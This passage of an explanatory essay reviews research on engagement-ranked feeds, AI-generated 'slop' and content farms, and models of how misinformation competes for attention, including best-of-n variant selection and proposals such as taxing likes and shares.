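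Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed and keep following them afterwards. Those who moved to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If the explanation is right, the Meta experiment came too late to detect an effect of ranking, because its participants had presumably spent years building their lists of friends and pages with the ranking switched on.

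Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed are different to begin with. Only 24% of the participants had done so, and they were somewhat older and better educated than the rest. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality. In any case, I would not put much weight on comparing X in 2023 with Facebook in 2020, since the platforms, owners and political news all differed.

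Opinions about Zelensky or a criminal investigation are also not false beliefs, so this experiment does not show that ranking makes people believe falsehoods. Deliberate re-ranking can change feelings quickly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's feelings towards the other party in ten days by re-ranking hostile posts on X.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while everyone who makes posts went on working for the same audience as before. This limits what they can show about selection, because ranking may also influence what people produce. Milli and colleagues note that the Meta experiment could not have detected such an influence.

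### Why platforms keep the reward

Even if ranking by engagement favours political tweets that users say they don't want, platforms may have something to lose by stopping. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) measured what they would lose from a related change, hiding toxic text. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group if software predicted that at least three in ten people would call them toxic. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen.

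The group became less active. A combined index of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, but time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day. People also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts will therefore probably lose some of its audience to rivals that don't.

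In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. People appeared to want more money to read further hateful posts, but not further posts that only contained swearing.

Toxicity and falsehood often occur separately, so hiding falsehoods might lose a platform more or less than this, but the commercial pressure is similar. In the Meta experiment, people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a New York University research centre. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the ranked group. Bagchi and colleagues mention claims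 by some Facebook employees that Meta withdrew its emergency changes for the sake of growth.

The toxic-content experiment also gives some evidence of how a feed affects what people write, which the other experiments leave out. The extension did not alter participants' own posts and comments, yet these became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. People evidently write more like what they read, so a ranking that shows them more hostility will also lead them to write more of it.

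### How much comes from people?

In a 2024 review, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues put most of the responsibility on people. They found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong reasons to look for it. They call it a common misperception that algorithms are largely responsible. The results from Mastodon and Twitter's early years support their view, since low-quality or false news drew extra reactions there with little or no help from ranking. So does another of the 2020 experiments, in which, Platformer reports, Facebook users whose feeds contained no reshared posts saw less news from untrustworthy sources. Much of that news had reached them because someone chose to share it.

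But ranking affects what people choose to follow or share. Gauthier and colleagues showed that the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow, so some people who seem to seek out a source may have first found it in that feed. Angry replies may create a similar loop. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that X's feed amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. This may be because Democrats reply to such posts to argue, but no experiment has yet confirmed that explanation.

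Assigning percentages to ranking and to people's own choices would therefore be misleading. Low-quality news gets extra reactions mainly because of people's own choices, and it gets them even without ranking. On X, ranking increases the anger, hostility and activists' posts that users see. Whether it also increases falsehoods depends on the feed's other rules, which probably outweighed any such effect on Facebook in 2020.

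The advantage that people give to low-quality news is also modest. Suppose false posts had an advantage of 1.07, in line with the 7% that Mosleh and colleagues measured for the lowest-quality sites, and that copies rose in proportion to engagement. In a feed that starts at 10% false, five rounds of faithful copying would raise the false share to 13.5%, compared with 46% at the advantage of 1.5 in the earlier example. Reaching 46% would take thirty rounds. How long thirty rounds last depends on how quickly and cheaply people can make each new round of posts.

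## What changes when content costs almost nothing to make?

Generative AI shortens each round of copying, because someone who notices a successful video can publish an imitation within hours. Thirty rounds take two and a half years if makers publish a new round of posts every month, and a month if they publish one every day. AI also lets one person try many more variants per round, and it makes it worthwhile to publish posts that used to cost more than they earned.

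The cost that matters is that of making one more post, which *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes as near zero. Suppose one video in 200 earns $500 and the rest earn nothing, so the average video earns $2.50. If each video takes an hour that the maker values at $10, the maker loses an average of $7.50 per video. If a generator cuts the cost to 10 cents, the maker gains an average of $2.40 per video. Low wages in other jobs also make this work more attractive. One student told MPR News (2025) that he made $9,000 in his best month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he could expect after graduating.

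Checking facts has probably not sped up as much as making content. If a video takes eight hours to make, an hour of checking adds an eighth to that time. If it takes five minutes to make, the same hour makes the whole job take thirteen times as long. AI can help with checking too, but a maker who earns by the view has little reason to use it that way unless viewers punish mistakes.

Most people who post are not running a business, and AI seems to have changed their output much less. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-writing detector on nearly a million LinkedIn posts and compared the first and second halves of each user's posting history. Users whose AI score rose by at least 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale posted 10.7% more often in the second half and got 5.6% more engagement per post. Users whose score fell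 by at least that much also posted more often, by 4.5%, but got 6.4% less engagement per post. These are correlations, and users may use more AI on posts they care about.

Readers apparently rewarded features common in AI-assisted posts rather than AI writing as such. An author's AI-assisted posts were longer than their other posts, had fewer links and more often asked for comments or follows. Ten such features accounted for 92% of the association between AI assistance and engagement. Wu and colleagues did not measure accuracy, though a post without a link gives readers less to check.

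### Keeping the best of many variants

Someone with an AI video generator can publish a hundred versions of a video and build on whichever does best. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this to opening a lock by trying every combination.

If engagement follows a normal distribution, then on average the best of 10 independent variants is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. The returns diminish, since going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds less than half as much as going from one to ten.

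Now suppose that each variant also has an accuracy score, again normally distributed, and that the correlation between accuracy and engagement is r. If a variant's engagement is e standard deviations above the mean, its expected accuracy, also in standard deviations, is

E(a | e) = r e

The winner's expected accuracy is therefore r times its expected engagement. The table shows the results for r = −0.2. In the last column, the least accurate 10% of all variants count as false.

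| Variants tried | Winner's expected engagement | Winner's expected accuracy | Chance that the winner is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | +1.54 | −0.31 | 16% |
| 100 | +2.51 | −0.50 | 21% |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | −0.65 | 26% |

The maker in this example never looks at accuracy, and the generator produces the same proportion of false variants throughout, so the whole change comes from keeping the winning variant.

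The correlation of −0.2 is an assumption, and these results depend on it. At zero correlation, the winner is as accurate as the average variant, however many the maker tries. With a positive correlation, which is plausible where the audience knows the subject well, trying more variants makes the winner more accurate. The 7% difference that Mosleh and colleagues found between links to the worst and best news sites suggests a weak relationship, at least for news links. At r = −0.05, the best of 1,000 variants is only 0.16 standard deviations less accurate than the average variant and has a 13% chance of being false.

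Real variants are also not fully independent. A hundred versions of one video with different captions share a topic, an account and most of their footage. If these shared features account for three quarters of the variance in engagement, the best of 100 is expected to score 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, instead of the 2.51 expected for independent variants.

Engagement is heavily skewed rather than normally distributed. In Wu and colleagues' data, the median post drew 66 reactions and 5 comments, while posts in the top 1% each drew at least 5,074 in total. This skew has little effect on the calculation, because the post with the most reactions also has the highest logarithm of reactions, and that logarithm is probably much closer to normally distributed. The skew matters more for income, since one successful post can pay for many failures.

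### How makers find out what works

Facebook's payments for AI images are a well-documented early case. Koebler reported in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (August 2024) that Facebook was using a bonus scheme to pay people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images. The creators were learning how to make the images and earn money from them from YouTube influencers and Telegram guides.

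One influencer, Gyan Abhishek, scrolled through successful pages and explained in Hindi why the pictures worked. He showed his viewers an AI image of a man being eaten by bugs, which had 700 likes within a few hours, and told them that Facebook paid $100 per 1,000 likes. He was promoting the business, so the rate may be exaggerated. He also said that American traffic paid better and that more unusual pictures would get more engagement. His viewers could start from images that had already done well, without running any trials themselves.

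Some creators also sell their methods. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed an entrepreneur called Xiaonan who runs six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. He said in a live tutorial that he had made more than $5,500 from TikTok in July, and he sells access to a chat group where he shares his most effective prompts, headlines and hashtags. Many of his pupils are housewives, students or unemployed people. Another maker described taking videos that had already proved popular on Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, and reposting them on TikTok with an AI translation.

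The AI "news" channels on YouTube are more plainly deceptive. In August 2026 Semafor described videos announcing that Costco was closing its stores, or that GM and Ford plants in California were shutting, although neither company has had a factory there for decades. Semafor did not identify the makers, but people mostly make such videos for advertising money. Many of the channels got few views and soon stopped posting, while others got tens or hundreds of thousands. One successful channel, New York Reports, began with an AI-generated presenter and later switched to what sounded like a real narrator. YouTube removed it and several similar channels as spam after Semafor asked about them.

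A month later Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, traced a related group of about a dozen channels with 45 million views. Their hosts were real people reading scripts that a language model had apparently written or helped to write. One host, an actor, said he was working through a broker called Casgains. Caleb Chan, a recent graduate, owns Casgains and a second company, Virelox. A casting notice from his companies offered $26 a video.

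Tani also found a Casgains dashboard that tracked the channels' results and labelled them "anti-Dem". It showed that 80% of one channel's viewers were male and 80% were over 55. Chan has written on X about testing YouTube's recommender. He claimed that he had 26 accounts post the same hashtag within ten minutes, and that he repeated this nine times. He told Semafor that Virelox is an independent publisher with a team of more than 50, that it uses no AI-generated anchors, and that it has no connection with New York Reports. *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reports that YouTube has since taken action against accounts that Semafor named.

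The career of one host, known as Felmon, suggests that the message matters little in this trade. He first appeared on a channel that attacked Donald Trump. The channel stopped posting in May 2026, when fewer of its videos were becoming popular. A few weeks later, he was attacking Democrats every day on New York Reports.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) documents a similar search for topics by 26 channels that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of a Ukrainian port. Several of the channels moved together from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab considers this consistent with testing which subjects draw the most engagement, although the focus of the news was also shifting. Some videos got fewer than ten views and others got millions, but each was cheap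 enough to make that the channels could afford the failures. The total of 1.8 billion views may overstate the success of the AI videos, because it counts all of each channel's views since it was created, and the oldest account dates from 2007. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not tell whether the channels' owners received any of the money.

*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) followed 340 pages, run largely from Vietnam, that sent readers to fabricated news sites carrying advertisements. The pages reused one story template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. Since 2025 they had published 355,296 posts, which drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each. The researchers checked 5,894 posts from the pages aimed at Canadians and found that 54% were false or unsupported.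 That is far above any plausible rate for social media as a whole, but the pages evidently had no need to avoid true stories, since nearly half the posts passed the check.

The AI-generated soldiers that spread on Facebook in 2026 appeal to sympathy instead of anger. The account America's Honor began posting in July and had more than 113,000 followers by early October. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one of its reels, in which a soldier asks viewers not to scroll on, tells them that his mother may lose her boy, and invites them to press "follow" if they support veterans. Wilkins attributes this genre to content farmers, who post low-quality material in bulk for money or clout.

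How these makers learned has to be inferred from what they post. Wilkins notes that "Wait, don't scroll" is a common greeting in the genre. WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore station, found similar pleas on pages showing elderly men in veterans' hats. Meta removed three of the pages after the station asked about them. Asking people to stop scrolling can help a post spread on any recommender that counts viewing time, so makers may have copied the plea from each other because it worked.

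Topics spread the same way. 404 Media reported in 2026 that Facebook content farms had begun posting AI-generated images opposing data centres. One campaigner took this as a sign of how uncontroversial that opposition had become.

### How much of the feed is synthetic?

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, the video-editing software company Kapwing opened one new TikTok account in May 2026 and classified the first 500 videos by eye. It counted 294 of them (59%) as AI slop, which it defines as careless, low-quality content generated automatically to collect views and subscribers or to sway political opinion.

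One account is weak evidence for a claim about TikTok as a whole. The 500 videos are not independent observations, because the recommender was adjusting to the account. When a researcher pauses over a video to decide whether it is AI-generated, the pause may cause the recommender to show more videos like it.

Kapwing took a separate sample of 10,742 videos from the pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories, and some accounts of the study mistakenly attach the 59% to this sample. Slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the children's category and about a third in science, health and history, but only 1.3% in fashion.

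Kapwing also says that TikTok shows new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube. The YouTube figure comes from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which used another single account in October 2025 and counted 104 slop videos (21%) among the first 500 short videos. The two counts were seven months apart, so part of the difference may be growth over time.

Stanusch and colleagues at the non-profit AI Forensics used a more careful method. In June 2025 they collected the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people coded each post independently, without seeing its caption or any AI label, and after some practice they disagreed on only about 4% of posts. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, compared with less than 5% on Instagram. Over 80% of the AI imagery on TikTok was photorealistic.

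The fairest comparison is between this one-quarter share and the one-third share that Kapwing found in health and history, since both come from hashtags. The two are reasonably close, given the year between them, but they measure different things. Stanusch and colleagues counted all AI imagery, good or bad, and chose some hashtags because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral. Weedon and colleagues report that experts have no agreed definition of slop, so any such comparison is rough.

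None of these figures measures deception. A cartoon that shows the wrong number of cookies may be bad for toddlers, but it deceives few people about the world. Vincent and Crisan (2026), in *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, looked instead at posts that were false or misleading. In four European countries in October 2025, 24% of such posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube contained AI-generated content, and over 83% of the posts with AI-generated content carried no AI label.

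At least three quarters of the misinformation in that sample was therefore made without AI. The 24% is also about the same as the share of AI imagery that Stanusch and colleagues found in TikTok's search results generally, so AI content was not clearly more common among falsehoods than elsewhere, though the samples differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

### Is demand the real limit?

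Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that misinformation was already plentiful, yet most people consumed very little of it, and the minority who consumed a lot wanted it. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, most of any additional misinformation will go unread.

Some newer evidence supports them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examines more than 5 million webpages and estimates that nearly 25% contained AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Much of the growth was on the least central pages, roughly those with the fewest links leading to them, and the most central pages were the least likely to contain AI text. Much AI text thus seems to be where few people will come across it. The many YouTube channels that died without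 an audience fit this pattern. Semafor also points out that people who want grim news about California could already get it from human-made conservative media.

But feeds also show people content they did not look for. In Kapwing's test, TikTok showed slop to a new account that had not searched for it, and Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord* describes fake combat footage reaching soldiers' relatives who were trying to follow a real war. Vincent and Crisan estimate that the share of misinformation, weighted by how many people saw each post, rose between their two measurements from about 20% to about 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to about 12% on YouTube. These increases count against the idea that demand holds exposure steady, though they do not show that AI was the cause.

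The calculation for the best of n still applies even if total attention is fixed and everyone watches 100 videos a day however many exist, because it concerns which videos fill those 100 places. If each place goes to the best of 100 variants instead of to a single attempt, then at a correlation of −0.2 the expected number of false videos among the 100 rises from 10 to 21.

Simon, Altay and Mercier would still be right if people wanted a fixed amount of falsehood, but that seems unlikely for most audiences. People who watch videos of AI-generated soldiers presumably want to honour soldiers, and would be just as happy with real ones. Other viewers enjoy stories about companies abandoning California. The supply of true ones depends on how many companies leave, while the supply of invented ones has no such limit. When true stories run short, people who want more on the subject can end up consuming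 false ones, which cheap generation lets makers supply quickly.

The objection is stronger for text. A false headline cost almost nothing to write long before language models existed, so AI could not make it much cheaper. Convincing video did cost money, so its supply should change the most.

Extra content also has less effect on subjects that already have many posts. If a recommender chooses from a million posts on a subject, having ten times as many would raise the selected post's expected engagement by only about 0.44 standard deviations. If accuracy and engagement have a correlation of −0.2, its expected accuracy would fall by 0.09 standard deviations. Going from 10 posts to 100 would have more than twice the effect. Synthetic variants should therefore matter most on subjects that still have few posts, such as an explosion in the past hour. Stanusch and colleagues found a clip suited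 to such a moment, which a YouTube channel specialising in synthetic explosions had published with an AI disclosure. Other people reposted it without the disclosure as real footage from Iran.

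## What do mathematical models of competing content predict?

A false post's advantage is unlikely to stay fixed at a value such as 1.07 or 1.5, because people respond to what they see. Viewers may become choosier as poor content accumulates. Their likes and shares change how posts are ranked for other people, and publishers change what they post when reactions rise or fall. Three recent models each work out the effects of one of these responses. The viewer and publisher models use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. In the ranking model, users instead click and share according to fixed rules.

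### Effort and selective viewing

In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) model content makers who choose between high and low effort. A high-effort item costs more to make, but both kinds earn the same reward per view, as on video sites that pay by the view. Viewers can be selective and spend time and trouble finding the high-effort items, or be passive and watch a random sample.

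| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of makers, each publishing one item per round | 20 |
| n | Number of viewers | 100 |
| σ | Share of all items that a viewer has time to watch | 0.5 |
| r | Maker's reward per view | 1 |
| b_H − b_L | Extra benefit to a viewer of a high-effort item over a low-effort one | 3 |
| c_A | Selective viewer's search cost per round | 2 |
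| c_H | Extra cost of making a high-effort item | 2 |

Let x be the share of makers who choose high effort and y the share of viewers who are selective. Both shares follow replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies with above-average payoff become more common. When there are enough high-effort items to fill a selective viewer's time (x ≥ σ), the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rnσy/x − c_H)

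dy/dt = y(1 − y)(mσ(b_H − b_L)(1 − x) − c_A)

The last bracket in each line is the difference in payoff between the two strategies. Passive viewers give every item the same number of views, so high-effort items gain extra views only from selective viewers, who add nσy/x views to each one. A passive viewer watches mσ items, a share 1 − x of them low-effort, and a selective viewer replaces each low-effort item with a better one.

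If high-effort items are scarcer than that (x < σ), selective viewers run out of them and fill the rest of their time with low-effort ones. In this range, searching becomes more worthwhile as x rises. It therefore pays best when x = σ, where the gain is mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L). If even this is too small to cover the cost of searching, so that

mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) < c_A

then every starting point leads to a state with no selective viewers and no high-effort makers, which Chujyo and colleagues call collapse. The reward r does not appear in this condition, so paying makers more per view cannot prevent a collapse of this kind.

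The model has three equilibria that can be stable:

| Equilibrium | High-effort share of makers | Selective share of viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary | rnσ/c_H | 1 |
| Coexistence | 1 − c_A/(mσ(b_H − b_L)) | c_H/(rnσ) times the high-effort share |

Collapse is always stable because extra effort brings no extra views when almost nobody searches, and searching is a waste of time when there is almost nothing good to find. One of the other two equilibria is also stable if searching can be worthwhile and a high-effort item would cover its cost if every viewer watched it (c_H < rn). That equilibrium is coexistence if the formula gives a selective share below 1. Otherwise, it is the boundary equilibrium, where all viewers are selective.

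With the values in the table of symbols, searching costs a viewer 2 and can gain them up to 15. The stable high-effort share is 1 − 2/30, or 93%, although only 3.7% of viewers are selective. So few are enough because they concentrate their views on high-effort items. If 3.7 selective viewers watch ten items each, the 18.7 high-effort items get 37 views, or about two apiece, which covers their extra cost of 2. A passive viewer's ten items include 0.67 low-effort ones on average. Replacing those with high-effort items would gain the viewer 0.67 × 3 = 2, which equals the cost of searching, so viewers have no reason to switch either.

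If low-effort items become more common, more viewers start to search, high effort becomes worthwhile again, and the high-effort share recovers through swings that gradually shrink. The recovery fails if the shares of high-effort makers and selective viewers both start too low. In this example, one point on the boundary between recovery and collapse is 6.7% of makers choosing high effort and 3.7% of viewers being selective.

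### More makers competing for the same attention

Because σ is a share, adding makers to the model also makes viewers watch more. With 10,000 makers and σ still at 0.5, each viewer would get through 5,000 items a round. The left side of the collapse condition also grows with m, which would suggest that a flood of content protects quality. But generative AI adds content without adding hours to the day. It is more realistic to hold each viewer's attention at ten items, so that σ = 10/m, and then solve the same equations for larger numbers of makers:

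| Makers | High-effort share | High-effort items | Selective viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 19 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 93% | 93 | 19% |
| 536 | 93% | 500 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 100% |

As the number of makers rises to about 536, viewers become more selective and the share of makers choosing high effort stays steady. Beyond that point, every viewer is already selective, and revenue can't support more high-effort items. A hundred viewers with ten views each generate 1,000 views, worth 1 apiece, which cover the cost of 500 high-effort items at 2 each. Every additional maker therefore chooses low effort.

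Surprisingly, what people watch improves as the number of makers grows. About 6% of views go to low-effort items when there are 20 makers, but none do when there are 10,000, because every viewer searches and finds ten good items. Low-effort makers then earn nothing, but they also spend nothing, so they have no reason to leave. Similarly, AI-generated text on the web has grown fastest on pages that few links lead to.

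However, the result assumes that finding ten good items is no harder among 10,000 than among 20. Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI may make searching harder. With 1,000 makers, the high-effort share starts to fall when c_A passes 15, and collapse is the only stable outcome above 29.7.

Suppose the search cost is proportional to the number of items a viewer has to inspect. With 20 makers, finding ten good items takes about 11 inspections, and the search cost is 2, or 0.19 per inspection. With 1,000 makers, half of them good, it takes 20 inspections and the search cost is 3.7, so searching is still worthwhile. With 10,000 makers, it takes 200 inspections and the search cost is 37, which exceeds the gain from searching, 28.5. Viewers stop searching, makers no longer gain from effort, and the system collapses. Under this assumption, the limit is about 7,500 makers.

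Generative AI may also make good content cheaper to produce. If it halved c_H, the same 1,000 views would support 1,000 high-effort items instead of 500. But *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) examines makers whose AI tools draw on other people's work, so that one maker's effort improves a rival's output. Each maker then has a reason to free-ride, which can lead to low effort from everyone or to a market that never reaches a stable state.

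Low-effort content can also be accurate, as a careless snapshot often is, and a forgery may take days of careful work. Chujyo and colleagues leave misinformation to later work. Adding it would require more than relabelling the model's content types, because their selective viewers always recognise quality once they make the effort to check. A fake that passed every inspection would earn as many views as real reporting, and if it cost less to produce, replicator dynamics would favour it however selective viewers became.

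In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) let makers choose quality and attention-getting tricks separately, rather than treating effort as a single scale. Users tolerate tricks only if the content is good enough to compensate, so at equilibrium makers who use more tricks also supply more quality. Immorlica and colleagues found the same correlation in Twitter data. They also show that making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people consume, presumably because makers who use fewer tricks have less to make up for. A well-made video may therefore be more manipulative than a shoddy one, so polish is not necessarily a sign of accuracy.

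### Ranking by likes and shares

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) centres on feeds that learn from other people's reactions, which Chujyo and colleagues' model does not include. It represents a news item's claim, such as an estimate of a vaccine's net benefit, as a point on a line, and the truth as another point on the same line. The items' claims and people's own beliefs both form bell curves around the truth.

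Before clicking, a person can see only which side an item is on. Most people prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. After clicking, a person may like or share the item, which Germano and colleagues call highlighting it. People do this only if the item is within half a standard deviation of their own belief, and they are more likely to do it if that belief is extreme. In the simplest version, the probability that someone is the kind of person who highlights at all is

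p(z) = 1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is the distance of their belief from the middle, in standard deviations. The probability is zero in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. Since few people hold very extreme beliefs, those who highlight are most numerous about 1.2 standard deviations out on either side.

An item gains one point of popularity for each click and a further η points if the person also highlights it. The platform chooses η and puts the most popular items first. In the long run, the clicks that go to items making claim y are approximately

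clicks(y) ≈ Λ[(1 + ημ(y))/(1 + ημ̄)] × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common such items are, μ(y) is the number of highlights they get per click, and μ̄ is the average of μ over all items. The fraction in brackets compares their popularity with the average. Λ is an increasing linear function that depends on how strongly people favour the top of the list.

Suppose 5% of clicks on moderate items and 30% of clicks on extreme items lead to a highlight, and the average is 10%. At η = 0, both kinds of item have a relative popularity of 1. At η = 10, moderate items have a relative popularity of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and extreme items have 4/2 = 2, so extreme items move up the list and get more clicks from everybody, including moderates.

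In Germano and colleagues' simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. Polarisation, measured as the gap between what the two sides read, grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, because people with strong views found more that they wanted to highlight. They call this effect "crowding out the truth", and it occurs even though nobody in the model wants to mislead anyone.

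The effect depends mainly on the assumption that people with extreme beliefs highlight more. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, a larger η still increases engagement but now improves accuracy. Most people and items are near the truth, so most highlights go to items near the truth, and clicks concentrate there.

The right assumption seems to vary by subject. Germano and colleagues rely partly on a 2015 study by Bakshy and others of more than 10 million American Facebook users. It found that people at the two ends of the political range accounted for a disproportionate share of the political and other hard news posted, but not of the sport and entertainment. Weighting likes and shares heavily should therefore harm political news most, and might help people find reliable hotel reviews. The effect on a fake photograph of a wood carving is hard to predict, because the photograph has no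 position on any such range.

The model also assumes that the truth lies in the middle of public opinion, which makes any extreme claim wrong by definition. If most people were mistaken and a determined minority were right, the extra weight on highlights might bring the minority's view to more people. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the truth is far from the point that divides the two sides.

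f(y) stays the same whatever people click on, so the items' makers do not react to clicks. If makers copied the most-clicked items, extreme items would also become more common, which would add a selection term like the one in the Price equation. The distortion would then build up from round to round, so the published figures may understate it.

Giving each side its own ranking increases engagement and polarisation in the model but has little effect on accuracy. People on the left see fewer claims from the right and more from the left, but the added claims are about as far from the truth as the ones they replace.

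### A tax on engagement

Since platforms gain from a large η and the public loses, Germano and colleagues propose that governments tax platforms for every highlight. If the tax is τ per highlight, the platform chooses η to maximise

Π(η) = E(η) − τH(η)

where H is the number of highlights and E is total engagement, the sum of clicks and highlights. They argue that a higher tax leads the platform to choose a lower η, and so brings people closer to the truth. Such a tax is attractive because a government could collect it without deciding which posts are true.

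In the model, the platform's response to the tax is all or nothing. Each person clicks on exactly one item whatever the ranking, so total clicks are a constant, C, and E(η) = C + H(η). The platform's objective is then C + (1 − τ)H(η), so it keeps η as high as it can while the tax τ is below 1, the value of a highlight to the platform, and sets η to zero when the tax is above 1. A real platform might respond more gradually, for instance if its ranking also affected how many people used it, but the model can't be used to estimate how large a tax would be enough.

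The tax would also discourage highlights on subjects where they help people find accurate information. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest higher rates for politics and health, although officials would then have to classify posts by subject. A platform could also switch to signals that the tax doesn't cover, such as viewing time.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update gave shares, reactions and comments more weight relative to clicks, which corresponds to raising η in the model. Germano and colleagues looked for an effect in opinion surveys by comparing how political views changed among people who were more and less exposed to Facebook.

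For Italy, the paper used 26,558 responses from the year around the update. Before the update, 36% of the whole sample placed themselves outside the moderate centre. That share then rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who relied on the internet to form political opinions than among other people, though the difference appeared only from the third month. The internet-reliant group's feelings about the various parties also became more polarised, by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57. The paper describes this as around 0.9 of a standard deviation, but dividing 0.067 by 0.57 gives about 0.12.

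In 11,234 US responses from 2016 to 2019, the share of people calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose 7.2 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, although the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from less than 1 point to about 14. Before the update, Facebook users were about 5 points less likely than the others to describe themselves that way, after adjustment for age, education and similar differences.

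These results fit the prediction about polarisation but do not test the one about truth, because neither survey measured false beliefs. The Italian survey also did not record who used Facebook. Italy held a general election in March 2018, but leaving out the months before it made the estimates larger if anything, which is evidence against the campaign as the explanation. Other events could still have affected internet users differently from non-users.

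The 2020 Facebook experiments that switched people to a chronological feed found no such change in attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that those experiments lasted three months and changed the feeds of only a small share of users, while the 2018 update changed everyone's at once. The reply is reasonable because the feedback in their model works through what other people highlight. But it also means that no experiment on a small sample could refute the model, so the case for it depends heavily on surveys like these.

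### Publishers who adapt to their readers

In the feedback model, distant claims draw extra reactions because some users like them. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) shows that false stories can draw more reactions even when every reader prefers accurate ones and the false ones are no more novel or exciting.

In the "misinformation game", a publisher puts out one story per round, true or false, and each reader decides whether to engage with it. Readers gain from engaging with true stories and lose from engaging with false ones. The publisher wants engagement with false stories only. The next story is true with probability α + γk after a true story and β + θk after a false one, where k is the fraction of readers who engaged with the previous story. The publisher chooses α, β, γ and θ.

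For one reader, let e_T be the share of all rounds in which the reader engages with a true story, and e_F the share in which the reader engages with a false one. Over many rounds, the share of stories that are false must be

F = (1 − α − γe_T − θe_F)/(1 − α + β)

This holds whatever the reader wants or does. For example, for a publisher with α = β = 0.9 and γ = θ = −0.8, F is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the reader's total engagement. A reader who ignores the publisher gets 10% false stories, one who engages half the time gets 50%, and one who engages with everything gets 90%.

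Now suppose the reader pays little attention to individual stories and alternates between engaging with 20% of them and engaging with 80%. In a spell of 100 stories at the low rate, 26 are false, compared with 74 in a spell of 100 at the high rate. Over both spells, the reader engages with 64 of the 100 false stories and only 36 of the 100 true ones, without choosing between true and false. Someone who saw only these totals would wrongly conclude that the reader prefers false stories.

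A reader who wants the truth has reason to alternate like this, because it seems sensible to read more during the low spell, when most stories are true, and less during the high spell, when most are false. If a false story harms the reader as much as a true one benefits them, the best constant rate is 25%, which holds the publisher to 30% false stories, but an inattentive reader may never find that rate.

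Stewart and colleagues simulated 100 million randomly chosen publisher strategies that respond to engagement, each facing an inattentive reader who was trying to engage more with true stories. They picked out the most successful misinformation strategies, those that published mostly false stories and got the most engagement with each. All of these published more false stories when engagement was high, and for 72% the increase was especially steep. When engagement fell, they tended to publish more true stories to regain the reader's engagement.

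The model therefore predicts that a publisher who wants to spread falsehoods will mix them with true stories. The Vietnamese-run Facebook pages fit this prediction, since nearly half of the posts researchers checked for accuracy passed. But a publisher who never thought about accuracy would also post a mix of true and false stories.

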